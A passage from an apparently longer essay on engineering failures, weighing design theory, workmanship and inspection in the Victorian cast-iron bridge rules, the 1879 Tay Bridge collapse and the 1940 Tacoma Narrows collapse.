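| Bending bars repeatedly with a revolving cam and releasing them suddenly | Repeated loads of a third of the breaking weight damaged the bars | Load cast iron to a sixth of its breaking weight at most, instead of a quarter |
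| Running a loaded carriage over bars at speed | Bars sometimes bent up to three times as far as under a standing load | Allow for extra bending in bridges shorter than 40 feet |

The Commission supplied rules backed by experiments, but not much theory. James and Galton ran about 400 tests with the moving carriage, but when the Commission repeated the experiment on real bridges at Ewell and Godstone, the effect was far smaller. Robert Willis, a Cambridge professor on the Commission, consulted the mathematician George Stokes about the difference, but the Commission did not conclusively explain it.

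The new limit of one-sixth would have required the Dee castings to be four times as strong, but the old limit of a quarter would already have required them to be more than two and a half times as strong. If the cause was overloading or a crack, preventing the collapse did not require the Commission's research.

Weiler writes that the Commission warned engineers about trussed girders but still accepted them as safe. It had little experimental data on them beyond a few preliminary tests by James, and relied mostly on the opinions of practising engineers. None of the experiments that Weiler describes looked for sideways buckling. If buckling broke the Dee girder, the Commission missed the cause, though its stricter limit might, by luck, still have helped by making girders heavier.

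Some engineers opposed rules altogether. Isambard Kingdom Brunel refused to condemn cast-iron beams and argued that someone might yet find a way to ensure sound castings. He also complained that regulation would hold back progress.

The limits of a rule without a theory soon became clear. In December 1849, Simmons inspected a new wrought-iron bridge at Torksey and would not approve it. John Fowler, its designer, accused him of applying the one-sixth limit, which the Commission's former chairman confirmed was meant only for cast iron. Simmons denied having used it, but he had no established rule for this kind of girder, and the type was too new to judge by comparison with others. He therefore proposed his own limit of 5 tons of stress per square inch. Model tests showed that the bridge met this limit, but he accepted the bridge only after full-scale tests, and on condition that the railway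 limited the weight of the ballast.

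## The Tay Bridge, 1879, with its wind loads, castings and inspection

Bouch designed the Tay Bridge with little regard for the wind, the foundry cast its columns carelessly, and nobody competent looked after the ironwork once trains were running. People have argued since 1880 about which of these brought the bridge down, and the answer depends largely on how hard the wind blew the night it fell.

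At 7.13 p.m. on 28 December 1879, the train passed the signal cabin at the south end of the bridge and moved out over the estuary. A gale was blowing almost straight across the track. John Watt, a railwayman keeping the signalman company, watched the tail lamps through a window. In the official report, which Banerjee excerpts on the Victorian Web, Watt describes sparks flying from the wheels for about three minutes, then a flash and total darkness. The high girders had turned over and fallen, along with most of the ironwork of the twelve piers beneath them. Searchers later found the engine with its throttle open and no sign of braking, so the crew probably had no warning.

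Bouch argued that the wind had blown the train off the rails and into a girder, much as Stephenson had blamed a derailment for the collapse at the Dee. The official inquiry rejected this. *Forensic engineering* (Lewis and Reynolds, 2002) points out that one collision could hardly have brought down twelve piers, and that only the last passenger carriage and the guard's van were seriously damaged. The injuries also count against a modern version of the theory, in which the van crushed people in the carriage ahead. *A Conflict of Interest at the Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry* (Shiels, 2022) reports that a Dundee doctor viewed sixteen of the bodies and found few wounds. He saw no marks of violence on a passenger who one historian thought had been crushed, though he examined only the outside of the bodies.

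### How a pier resisted the wind

Bouch had planned brick piers, but much of the riverbed could not safely carry their weight. Where the piers stood on gravel, he stopped the brickwork and masonry just above high water and put lighter cast-iron columns on top. Each pier under the high girders had six columns in two groups of three, braced by horizontal struts and diagonal ties of wrought iron. Only this bracing connected the two groups, so Lewis and Reynolds describe each pier as two separate towers.

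When wind pushes the top of such a pier sideways, each rectangle of columns and struts leans, so one diagonal gets longer and the other gets shorter. The tie along the lengthening diagonal goes into tension and resists the movement, while the other tie, a thin flat bar, buckles and provides almost no resistance. The wind also tends to tip the whole pier over, pressing the columns on the sheltered side harder onto their base and pulling up on the windward columns, which the weight of the bridge holds down.

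A bolt joined each tie to a lug, a projection cast in one piece with the column. The columns were mostly in compression, which suits cast iron, but a tie under load put its lug in tension. If a lug broke, its tie stopped working and the neighbouring ties had to carry more.

The base was weak too. Henry Law, the engineer who reported on the wreck for the Court of Inquiry, found that the bolts holding down the columns passed through only the top two courses of stone. Deeper bolts would have had more masonry to hold them down. The bolts also had no anchor plates at their lower ends and relied on cement that had barely stuck to the stone.

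### Castings and loose ties

The contractors, Hopkins, Gilkes & Co., cast the columns at a foundry in Wormit, near the southern end of the bridge. Law found columns with much thicker metal on one side than on the other. He also found filler in large blow holes, the cavities that gas leaves in a casting. Lugs often broke while the columns lay in the yard, and foundrymen sometimes "burned" them back on with molten iron. Law thought nobody who understood how much depended on the lugs could have approved of this.

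It is unclear how many of the repaired lugs ended up in the bridge. Lewis and Reynolds enlarged the inquiry's photographs of the wreckage and concluded that such casting defects were intermittent. But the lugs' bolt holes were faulty throughout the bridge. The foundry cast the holes with a taper and nobody drilled them straight, so each bolt pressed on only a short part of its hole.

The ties also worked loose. Workmen had tightened each one by driving a pair of wedges into a slot in the bar. Law calculated that the surface taking the pressure was about a fifth of the size it should have been. It was also rough, so a slight strain could crush the points of contact and slacken the tie. In October 1878, less than five months after passenger trains began running, the bridge's inspector, Henry Noble, heard the bars chattering as a train passed overhead. He cut strips of iron and hammered them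 into the gaps, eventually at about 150 joints. He did not report the loose ties because he thought he could fix them himself.

The strips stopped the noise without restoring the bracing. Henry Rothery, the inquiry's chairman, observed in his report that by the time a tie goes slack, the columns may already have shifted, and packing the joint does not push them back. In the summer of 1879, painters felt the piers sway whenever a train crossed. One saw water spill from a pail well before the train reached him. Lewis and Reynolds put the movement at two or three inches at the top of a pier, and estimate that looseness in the joints alone would have allowed about four inches.

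### Why the lugs broke at 22 tons

David Kirkaldy, who ran a respected testing laboratory in London, pulled five of the surviving tie assemblies until they broke for the inquiry. All five failed at the lugs, at an average load of 22.2 tons. Martin and MacLeod, in *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited* (2004), calculate that a pair of sound lugs would have held 59 tons.

They get this figure by multiplying the area of iron that had to break by the iron's tensile strength, 9 tons per square inch. The method assumes that the stress is the same all over that area, which is true only if the bolt presses on the middle of the lug's thickness. The holes tapered from 1.25 inches across at one face of the lug to 1.125 inches at the other. The bolt therefore pressed near the narrow end, and it bent the lug as well as stretching it. For a load P acting at a distance e from the middle of a lug of thickness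 c and width b, the bending moment is P × e, and the greatest stress is:

stress = P/A + Pe ÷ (bc²/6) = (P/A) × (1 + 6e/c)

A is the area of iron, b × c. If the bolt presses on the middle of the lug, e is zero and the stress is P/A. For the strength to fall from 59 tons to 22.2, the factor 1 + 6e/c must be about 2.67, so e/c is about 0.28. The bolt would then press a little over halfway from the middle to the face.

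Martin and MacLeod think the taper could easily have had this effect. But they inferred the distance from the test results instead of measuring it, so their calculation shows only that the taper could explain the whole loss of strength. Blow holes or poor iron may have contributed.

The ties were also weaker than their design strength of 32.5 tons. When Kirkaldy tested them without the lugs, they broke at their bolt holes at an average of 25.6 tons, so perfect lugs would have made the bracing only about 15 per cent stronger.

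Even 22.2 tons may be too high for the night of the storm. Kirkaldy loaded the joints slowly, which gave the wrought-iron bolts time to bend into the taper and spread the load. Lewis and Reynolds argue that sudden loads would have broken the lugs sooner. Martin and MacLeod report separate tests in which fast loading lowered the strength of cast iron by 10 to 15 per cent.

### Who checked the bridge

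Testing one complete joint before construction would have exposed the weakness. The Open University's *Myths persist* reports that Bouch asked Kirkaldy to test the wrought-iron ties and that the foundry tested samples of its cast iron. But nobody asked for a test of the tie, bolt and lug together.

A reviewer with only the drawings might have missed the problem. The trade journal *The Engineer* analysed the bridge in January 1880 and found no obvious weakness. Its analysis expressed a good deal of confidence in the cross-bracing, according to the magazine's modern article *January 1880 the aftermath of the Tay Bridge disaster*. Someone checking the castings at the foundry had a much better chance of finding the problem, because he could have put a bolt through a lug and seen how badly it fitted.

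Major-General Hutchinson inspected the finished bridge in February 1878 for the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety. He ran six coupled 73-ton locomotives across it at 40 miles per hour and found only moderate bending and no looseness in the bracing. This tested the bridge severely under vertical load but showed little about its resistance to wind. Hutchinson recommended a speed limit of 25 miles per hour and said he would like to watch a train cross in a high wind. An MP named Anderson later complained, in a debate recorded in Hansard, that Hutchinson had left this as a suggestion. The Board defended its inspector by arguing that an inspection did not guarantee a design.

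After the bridge opened, Noble spent most of his time dealing with currents that were eroding the riverbed around the piers. He told the inquiry that Bouch had not instructed him to inspect the ironwork. His own reports to Bouch contradict this, but they never mention the loose ties. The railway company let trains exceed the speed limit. Complaints to the stationmaster about the shaking, including one from the Provost of Dundee, had no effect.

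Because Bouch was in charge at every stage, Hutchinson's three-day inspection was the only substantial check by someone who did not answer to him or to the firms building and running the bridge.

### How much more wind sound bracing would have survived

Martin and MacLeod made a computer model of one pier with a train above it. In the model, the windward columns begin to lift in a wind of about 53 miles per hour, taking two courses of masonry with them. Photographs of the wreck show masonry lifted in this way. The lifting puts more load on the ties, and the bracing then fails at about 66 miles per hour if it is as weak as the weakest joint Kirkaldy tested, or at about 68 if it has the average strength.

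Between those two speeds, the load on the most heavily loaded part of the bracing rises by about 0.85 tons for each extra mile per hour. Extending that slope gives a rough idea of how stronger bracing would have performed. The last two speeds in the table are estimates made this way, not results that Martin and MacLeod published.

| Bracing | Load at failure (tons) | Wind speed at failure (mph) |
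|---|---|---|
| As built, average of Kirkaldy's tests | 22.2 | 68 |
| Sound lugs, but ties as Kirkaldy found them | 25.6 | about 72 |
| Sound lugs, and ties at their design strength | 32.5 | about 80 |

Sound lugs alone would have let the bridge withstand winds only about 4 miles per hour faster. Sound ties and lugs together would have raised that gain to about 12 miles per hour, or nearly 40 per cent more wind pressure, since pressure increases with the square of the speed. Strengthening the bracing further would have achieved little without a better base. Experts at the inquiry calculated that a pressure of about 35 pounds per square foot would topple a pier, which is roughly what an 80-mile-an-hour wind exerts on Martin and MacLeod's scale.

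Nobody measured the wind at the bridge. Captain Scott, whose training ship lay half a mile downriver, judged it to be force 10 or 11 on the Beaufort scale, which grades winds from 0 to 12 by their visible effects. Observers near Dundee, who took readings twice a day, recorded nothing above force 9 while the bridge stood, but they did so an hour and three-quarters after it fell. Benjamin Baker, an engineer who gave evidence for Bouch, thought the storm was weaker. He examined nearby walls, signal boxes and other structures for damage and concluded that the wind pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds per square foot.

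In their 2004 paper, Martin and MacLeod put the top of force 10 at 28 pounds and the top of force 11 at 36. A storm in that range could have destroyed the bridge as Gilkes built it, but with sound bracing it would probably have survived all but the very top of the range. In *Fatigue Theory*, a later reply to critics on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages, Martin raises the figure for force 10 to 65 pounds, now counting gusts of 104 miles per hour instead of the mean speed of 66. Martin and Shiels (2026), in *The Tay Bridge disaster of 1879*, conclude that even a perfectly built bridge would have fallen that night.

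The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the bridge's earlier survival. Observers near Dundee recorded winds of force 8 or 9 on 52 occasions while it stood. If gusts exceed the mean wind speed by as much as Martin supposes, a force 9 gale would have gusted to more than 80 miles per hour at the height of the girders. That exceeds even the 75 miles per hour that Martin and Shiels now give as the minimum needed to break the bracing, so the bridge should probably have fallen sooner. It probably survived partly because a short gust seldom strikes the whole of a 245-foot girder at full strength.

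Good workmanship might therefore have saved the bridge in this storm, but with a factor of safety not far above 1. According to Martin, engineers of the period normally expected 4 or 5.

### The dispute over fatigue

Lewis and Reynolds accept Baker's low estimate of the wind, so they need another reason for the collapse. They suggest that a slight kink in the track made each train lurch sideways as it entered the high girders. In their account, the lurch set the piers swaying, and they swayed further as the joints loosened. The repeated pulling started fatigue cracks in the lugs. On the last evening, an earlier local train broke many of the weakened lugs as it crossed in the gale, and the heavier train from Edinburgh then caused the collapse.

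Their evidence is the testimony about swaying and the photographs. One broken lug has lines across its surface that seem to mark where a growing crack paused. Several others had cracked on one side only, which suggests that they did not all break in a single pull.

Martin and MacLeod replied that the bridge had not stood long enough for its lugs to fail by fatigue. They multiplied its working life of two years and four months by 40 trains a day and by the number of times each train would make a pier sway, and got 74,000 loading cycles. Modern cast iron of similar strength survives about a million cycles at up to 47 per cent of its breaking load. The lugs were also less severely loaded than a test bar, because the ties could only pull on them. A casting specialist told Martin and MacLeod that he had examined hundreds of cracked iron castings in 30 years. Apart from parts that rotated at high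 speed, he could recall only one that had failed by fatigue, in a printing press from 1862.

Martin and MacLeod also estimated that gusts of wind had used up 7 per cent of the lugs' fatigue life, where 100 per cent would mean failure. They could not make the same estimate for passing trains because they could not calculate the force that trains put on the lugs.

In 2011 Lewis and his colleague C. R. Gagg objected that Victorian iron was poorer than modern iron, and that thick castings may withstand repeated loads of only 34 per cent of their strength. Martin then raised his estimate from 74,000 cycles to 370,000, mostly because a new calculation showed a pier swaying 0.94 times a second rather than the 0.2 he had assumed. Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages now put the fatigue damage from wind at 16 per cent, or 62 per cent if the iron could withstand repeated loads of only 33 per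 cent of its strength.

Martin still considers fatigue a minor cause, but 62 per cent is too high to dismiss and may be an underestimate. He based his percentages on an assumed strength of 40 tons, midway between the calculated and measured strengths, so his safe limit for repeated loads, at 33 per cent, is about 13 tons. In 2004 the limit was 10.4 tons because he and MacLeod had used the measured strength of 22.2 tons. Taking 33 per cent of 22.2 tons would lower the limit to about 7 tons and increase the calculated damage further.

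Fatigue may well have cracked some of the lugs, but the argument that it was the main cause depends heavily on the wind having been weak. The witness on the water and the Dundee record both suggest the wind was strong. Martin and Shiels report that most commentators with a structural background blame the wind, while most materials specialists blame fatigue. Martin is a party to this dispute, so their review is not neutral.

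If fatigue was the main cause, engineers lacked one piece of relevant knowledge. They knew from Wöhler's tests on railway axles in Germany that repeated loads could crack metal, but those tests ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of cycles. They knew little about cracking after far fewer cycles under heavier stress. The collapse would still be largely a failure of practice, because straight bolt holes and tight ties would have reduced both the stress in the lugs and the swaying.

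### What engineers knew about wind

Bouch made no special allowance for wind in his design. In October 1869 he had written to William Yolland, an inspector at the Board of Trade, to ask whether he needed to take wind into account for open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet, adding that he thought not. Yolland replied three days later that the Board did not take it into account for such spans. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages, reproduces both letters.

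The reply excuses Bouch less than it might seem to. He had asked about the girders, but the wind was more dangerous to the tall piers, which the letters do not mention. He also lengthened the spans afterwards. The original plan had fourteen high girders of 200 feet, but the project was late and over budget, so he reduced them to thirteen, eleven of 245 feet and two of 227, which saved the cost of a pier. Each remaining pier had to resist the wind on a longer stretch of bridge, and all the high spans now exceeded the limit in Yolland's letter.

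Bouch's other authority was George Airy, the Astronomer Royal. In 1873 Airy advised on a suspension bridge that Bouch hoped to build over the Forth. He expected local pressures of up to 40 pounds per square foot, but an average of no more than 10 over the whole of a long span. He was right that the average would be lower than the local peak, but 10 pounds was far too low. His advice was also for a bridge with much longer spans than the Tay's.

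Engineers elsewhere allowed for far more wind pressure, about 55 pounds per square foot in France and 50 in the United States. Americans had been building light truss bridges for twenty years and had lost some to the wind. Martin and Shiels write that the American engineer T. C. Clarke, who read a paper to the Institution of Civil Engineers shortly before the Tay Bridge opened, was shocked by how little attention British engineers paid to wind. They add that British engineers could not easily get records of the American failures.

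For an ordinary British designer, this puts the wind allowance at level 2, knowledge that existed in another country. Bouch has less excuse, because he was building the longest bridge in the world and knew enough to ask about wind. He could have asked a French or American engineer as easily as he asked an astronomer.

Bouch had also built better piers before. Lewis and Reynolds note that the piers of his earlier viaduct at Belah in the Pennines had a different type of joint and a wider base. They also describe Gustave Eiffel's viaducts of the early 1870s, which had riveted plates at the joints, piers that spread at the base and, in one case, a staircase inside each pier for inspection. Lewis and Reynolds do not know why Bouch used a poorer joint on the Tay, but suspect he was saving money. If so, that part of the design belongs at level 4, where the designer has the knowledge and does not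 apply it.

A proper wind allowance would probably have saved the bridge even with the same bad castings. Suppose Bouch had designed for the American 50 pounds with a factor of safety of 4, so that the bracing could withstand 200. The real bracing had a strength of 22.2 tons where the design called for 32.5. The same proportional shortfall would have left the stronger bridge able to withstand about 137 pounds, twice Martin's highest figure for a force 10 gust. The bridge would also have needed a wider base and deeper holding-down bolts. Bouch could have made these changes without new science, because the 50-pound figure was already in use abroad.

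### Two reports and a conflict of interest

The inquiry's three commissioners were Rothery, a lawyer with a degree in mathematics; Yolland, by then Chief Inspector of Railways; and William Barlow, president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. They agreed that the bridge fell because its cross-bracing and fastenings were too weak to withstand the gale, but they signed two separate reports.

Rothery's report called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", and held Bouch mainly to blame for all three. Rothery also criticised the contractors, who had left the foundry almost entirely to a foreman moulder, and the railway company, which had ignored the speed limit. He had heard evidence that a properly built bridge might have withstood a wind pressure of 60 to 70 pounds per square foot. But other experts thought 35 pounds would topple a pier, so he may have overrated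 the design.

Yolland and Barlow's report was much shorter and blamed nobody, because they thought assigning blame was outside their instructions. Rothery wrote that he did not think they disagreed with him about Bouch. Martin suggests they may also have held back because, as engineers, they sympathised with Bouch, given how little the profession knew about wind, and because Yolland had advised him on the original design.

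Shiels argues that Yolland's letter made the inquiry unfair, since Yolland was judging a design he had advised on, and that Rothery should have recognised the conflict of interest and acted on it. This seems right as a point of procedure, but the conflict probably made little difference to the technical findings, because Rothery reached the same ones and Kirkaldy's tests supported them. It may have mattered more to the question of blame, since Yolland had good reason not to dwell on what the Board of Trade had told engineers about wind.

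The Board invited the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief public prosecutor, to bring charges against Bouch. He refused on the grounds that Bouch had acted in good faith and been misled by the defective science of the time. No other official judged Bouch as generously or came as close to calling the collapse a failure of theory. Defective science accounts better for the advice from Yolland and Airy than for the tapered holes or the loose ties. Bouch had also told the inquiry that a substantial allowance for wind would have raised the cost of the bridge. Anderson blamed the low price for the poor workmanship as well. Parliament had approved the bridge at £350,000, whereas he had heard that one of the same length at Montreal cost over £1 million.

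Yolland and Barlow recommended giving engineers rules for wind pressure, and the Board appointed a commission that included both men and George Stokes, who had worked on moving loads after the Dee collapse. The commission told designers to allow for 56 pounds per square foot, almost the same figure French engineers had been using before the Tay Bridge fell. Baker and John Fowler later built a heavily braced bridge over the Forth in place of Bouch's suspension design.

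## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940, and the neglect of moving air

The builders of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did their work well. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the federal investigation, praised the materials and workmanship and found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including a steady wind. The bridge fell because the wind made its deck twist back and forth, and Moisseiff had designed it with a theory that dealt only with bridges at rest. The dispute about Tacoma is therefore mostly about what a designer in 1938 could have known about moving air, and whether he needed to know it to build a safe bridge.

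### What deflection theory calculated

The stiffening truss along the deck of a suspension bridge spreads the weight of each lorry over many hangers, so that the cables change shape less. Nineteenth-century designers used elastic theory, which treats the cables as if they kept their original shape. The theory overestimates how much bending the truss has to resist, so they made their trusses deep. The truss of the Williamsburg Bridge in New York (1903) was 40 feet deep.

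Josef Melan, an Austrian engineer, developed deflection theory, which accounts for the bridge's change of shape under load. The bridge's own weight keeps the cables tight, and a tight cable is hard to pull out of line, so the cables resist much of the disturbance. The calculated bending in the truss is therefore smaller, and the designer can make the truss shallower and cheaper. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) reports that Moisseiff translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909.

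The tension that provides this stiffness depends on the weight w of each foot of the bridge, the span L and the sag s of the cables:

horizontal tension = w × L² ÷ (8 × s)

The main span at Tacoma weighed 5,700 pounds per foot, was 2,800 feet long and had a sag of 232 feet. The formula gives a tension of about 24 million pounds, shared between two cables. An earlier design by Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state of Washington, had a span of 2,600 feet and a sag of 260. For the same weight per foot, Moisseiff's longer span and flatter cables produced 30 per cent more tension. He argued that these changes, together with shorter side spans, made it possible to leave out the stiffening trusses almost entirely.

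This was reasonable for the loads that the theory covered. But deflection theory is static. It finds the position in which a bridge comes to rest under a given load, and its equations have no terms for the inertia of a moving deck or for wind forces that change as the deck moves. Designers treated wind as a steady sideways push and calculated how far the deck would bow. A deck can pass that calculation and still oscillate until it breaks, because whether an oscillation grows depends on how much energy it gains and loses in each cycle.

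### A narrow and very light deck

The Tacoma bridge was much lighter and narrower for its length than the George Washington Bridge in New York, which Moisseiff's allies could cite as a precedent. The New York bridge had opened in 1931 with almost no stiffening truss, but it weighed about 31,000 pounds per foot, more than five times as much as the Tacoma bridge. Most of the dimensions below come from *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, by the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT).

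| Bridge or design | Main span (ft) | Width (ft) | Span ÷ width | Depth of truss or girder (ft) | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington, 1931 | 3,500 | 106 | 33 | Almost none | – |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 90 | 47 | 25 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 74 | 31 | 11 | 209 |
| Eldridge's design for Tacoma, 1938 | 2,600 | 39 | 67 | 25 | 104 |
| Moisseiff's Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 72 | 8 | 350 |

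The Tacoma span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge. A narrow deck is easier to twist because its two cables are close together and have little leverage. Tacoma's deck was also stiffened by two shallow girders, which resist twisting poorly. Deep trusses on both sides, with bracing across the top and bottom, form something like a box, which is far harder to twist than a flat strip.

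Traffic surveys had justified only two lanes, so Eldridge's bridge would have been almost as narrow. The designs differed mainly in their stiffening. Eldridge wanted open trusses 25 feet deep, which the wind could blow through, but Moisseiff replaced them with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, which blocked it.

### How the deck twisted

On the morning of 7 November 1940, Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, was at the bridge to study its movements for the state. The wind was 38 miles per hour at first and reached 42 by ten o'clock. Waves about three feet from crest to trough were running along the deck at 38 cycles a minute. Shortly after ten, the motion slowed to 12 cycles a minute and the deck began to twist, one side rising as the other fell. It had often bounced before, but it had never twisted like this. The deck tilted as much as 45 degrees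 each way.

The deck lasted about an hour. A 600-foot section fell at 11:02, and most of the remaining main span followed about six minutes later, according to *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015). The paper also reports that the familiar video copies of the film show the twisting 50 per cent too fast, so timing it from the video gives 18 cycles a minute.

The twisting is an example of flutter, oscillation that grows because the structure's own motion draws energy from a steady wind. A one-line equation describes how this happens. Let θ be the angle of twist, θ′ the speed at which the angle changes, and θ″ the rate at which that speed changes. MIT OpenCourseWare teaches the collapse with an equation of this form:

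θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here ω depends on the deck's stiffness and mass, and determines how fast the deck swings. The bridge's own damping, b, represents friction and the other losses that bring a swinging bridge to rest. The wind's contribution, a, increases with wind speed. The size of the swings is proportional to e^((a − b)t/2), where t is time. The swings die away while a is smaller than b, but once the wind is strong enough for a to exceed b, the net damping is negative and even a tiny twist will grow.

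Suppose friction alone would make each twisting swing of the deck 2 per cent smaller than the last, and the wind adds 5 per cent. Each swing is then 3 per cent larger than the one before, and at 12 swings a minute their size doubles in about two minutes. These figures are invented, and on a real bridge other effects slow the growth as the swings get large. But if the wind added more to each swing than friction removed, a stronger deck might only have taken longer to break.

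Tacoma's deck was prone to flutter. Its cross-section looked like a very wide letter H, with the roadway as the crossbar. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, explains that this shape readily produced a vortex, or swirl of air, at its upwind edge, and that the deck was too weak to resist twisting. Each vortex drifted across the deck and pulled on the surface as it passed. Above a certain wind speed, the deck's own movement timed the vortices so that they tended to pull it in the direction it was already turning, which fed the wind's energy into the twisting.

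### Why resonance is the wrong explanation

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* explained it as resonance, and physics textbooks repeated this for decades. Resonance occurs when regular pushes match the rate at which something naturally swings, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. The wind at Tacoma was not gusting once every five seconds, in time with the bridge's motion, so resonance would require another source of regular pushes. The usual candidate is the train of vortices that forms behind any blunt object in a steady wind, whether or not the object moves.

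K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan set out the case against this in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1991. One of their objections was that the frequencies do not match. Engineers estimate the frequency of such vortices as:

vortices per second = S × wind speed ÷ depth of the object

S is a number measured by experiment for each shape, and it is about 0.11 for a deck like Tacoma's. The wind was blowing at 42 miles per hour, or 61.6 feet per second, and the girders were 8 feet deep, so vortices would have formed about 0.85 times a second, or 51 times a minute. The deck was twisting 12 times a minute. The vortices would have matched that rate only in a wind of about 10 miles per hour.

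Resonance also fades when the wind gets too fast for the vortex frequency to match the bridge's own, whereas Olson and colleagues report that this kind of twisting gets stronger as the wind rises. Ordinary vortices may well have caused the earlier bouncing, which, at 38 cycles a minute, was much closer to the vortex frequency.

The distinction between resonance and flutter affects how we judge Moisseiff. Every engineer of his time understood resonance, so a resonant collapse would suggest an elementary oversight, but very few bridge engineers had heard of flutter.

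### What started the twisting

Researchers still disagree about why the deck changed so suddenly from bouncing to twisting. The 1941 investigators thought a clamp on the north cable at the middle of the span had slipped. The cable then hung in two unequal lengths, which unbalanced the deck and probably started the twisting.

Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, argue instead that the instability came purely from the structure. In their mathematical model, vertical bouncing beyond a threshold makes the bridge unstable in torsion, so a slight twist can grow by taking energy from the bouncing. Using Tacoma's dimensions, they calculated thresholds consistent with what observers saw on the day of the collapse.

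This might explain how the twisting began, but it explains less convincingly why it continued for an hour. Rigid models of a short length of the Tacoma deck also twisted violently in a wind tunnel. These models had no cables or hangers, so the wind alone must have been enough to drive them. Green and Unruh (2006), in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge*, traced the feedback to large vortices above and below the deck. A preprint of their paper, *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, compares this with London's Millennium footbridge, which closed soon after opening in 2000 because of feedback between its swaying and the people walking across it.

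Either explanation points to a gap in theory. Bridge designers in 1938 had no theory of how wind makes a blunt deck flutter or of how bouncing turns into twisting.

### What engineers knew about flutter in 1938

People in other professions knew a good deal about vibration caused by moving air. Wings and tails had fluttered on First World War aircraft, and researchers in England and Germany began to explain this in the 1920s. In 1932 J. P. Den Hartog published an analysis of why power lines coated in sleet "gallop" in a steady wind. Theodore Theodorsen published his theory of flutter in thin wings in the United States in 1935. Scanlan writes that this part of the science was firmly established by the mid to late 1930s.

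Suspension bridge designers did not connect it with their own work. The historian David Billington, whom WSDOT quotes, found "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all" among them. After the collapse, Moisseiff said he was completely at a loss to explain it.

As far as calculation is concerned, the missing knowledge was at level 1 on the six-level scale, since nobody could have predicted Tacoma's flutter from equations. The wing theory existed in another profession, which suggests level 2, but a designer who borrowed it would have got the wrong answer, because air flows smoothly around a thin wing but breaks away from the sharp edges of a girder and forms vortices. Friedrich Bleich of Columbia University did apply Theodorsen's theory to the Tacoma collapse in 1948, and Scanlan says it was clearly the wrong theory for the purpose. Bleich chose it even though he knew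 that the bridge had twisted apart and engineers had studied the problem intensively for eight years.

Aircraft engineers did have a habit of testing models in wind tunnels, which would have helped. For the 1941 report, Professor Dunn of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) put a model of a section of the deck in a wind tunnel, set it twisting, and measured how the air changed the damping. The investigators submitted their report less than five months after the collapse, so the work did not take long. To do the same test in 1938, Dunn would have needed only the drawings and a reason to suspect the wind, not the wreckage or a theory of blunt bodies.

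It is hard to say that Moisseiff should have had that reason. Storms had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but the most recent case was half a century old, and nobody had shown that a bridge as large as Tacoma's was at risk. Wind-tunnel tests were not yet normal for bridges, so omitting one was not bad practice by the standards of the time.

### The verdict of 1941

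The three investigators were Othmar Ammann, who had designed the George Washington Bridge; Theodore von Karman, a leading aerodynamicist; and Glenn Woodruff, an experienced bridge engineer. Griggs (2022) reprints all fifteen of their conclusions in a second article.

Several of the investigators' conclusions support the view that theory was missing. They wrote that engineers had not realised a suspension bridge of this size could be affected by the wind forces that had destroyed smaller ones. They observed that a bridge can be stiff enough by the usual static standards and still lack resistance to dynamic forces. They also thought the government agencies that paid for the bridge had been justified in trusting such experienced consultants, and had supervised its construction competently.

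The counterfactual test gives an unusually clear result here because the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was built carefully from sound materials and still collapsed. Investigators of other collapses have to imagine how the same design would have performed under those conditions.

The investigators were less sure about the aerodynamics. They attributed the bouncing to turbulence in the wind and found no convincing evidence that the bridge was aerodynamically unstable in its vertical motion. But they concluded that once twisting started in a high wind, it tended to increase, and Dunn's measurements supported this. Scanlan considers their report the most accurate of the early accounts and suspects that later writers got the collapse wrong because too few had read it.

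The investigators had no doubt that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, which favours the opposite view. They expected further research mainly to make such bridges cheaper. They presumably meant that a designer who could not predict flutter could still avoid it by making the deck heavier and stiffer. If so, engineers could have bridged the Narrows safely without a theory of flutter, but only with a less slender bridge.

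Ammann had some stake in both findings. He had worked closely with Moisseiff, and his own Bronx-Whitestone Bridge had the same kind of solid girder. A finding of negligence would have raised awkward questions about his bridge, and a finding that engineers could not build long spans safely would have alarmed the owners of every such bridge in the country. Hindsight also made it easier to conclude that enough knowledge had existed, because by March 1941 everyone knew which proportions to avoid.

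### A cheaper design and two trusting reviews

Eldridge estimated that his bridge would cost $11 million. The Public Works Administration (PWA), the federal agency that would pay 45 per cent of the cost, thought this too much. Moisseiff said he could bring it down to $7 million. According to WSDOT, the PWA made its grant conditional on the state hiring outside consultants. Eldridge later claimed that Moisseiff had approached PWA officials himself and that they had then pointed the state to him. The PWA denied expressing a preference for anyone. The finished bridge cost $6.4 million.

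The trusses were replaced to save money, so cost cutting was one of the causes. But the cheaper bridge was safe according to accepted theory, and there is no sign that Moisseiff or the PWA knowingly took a greater risk, as Bouch may have done with his cheaper joints on the Tay.

Moisseiff's judgment is easier to criticise. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, the most slender of his recent projects, had a span 209 times the depth of its girders. At Tacoma the ratio was 350, an increase of two-thirds in one step. Tacoma's ratio of span to width was also far higher than the Golden Gate Bridge's. He had been a consultant on several of America's longest suspension bridges, but Tacoma was the first for which he was the principal designer.

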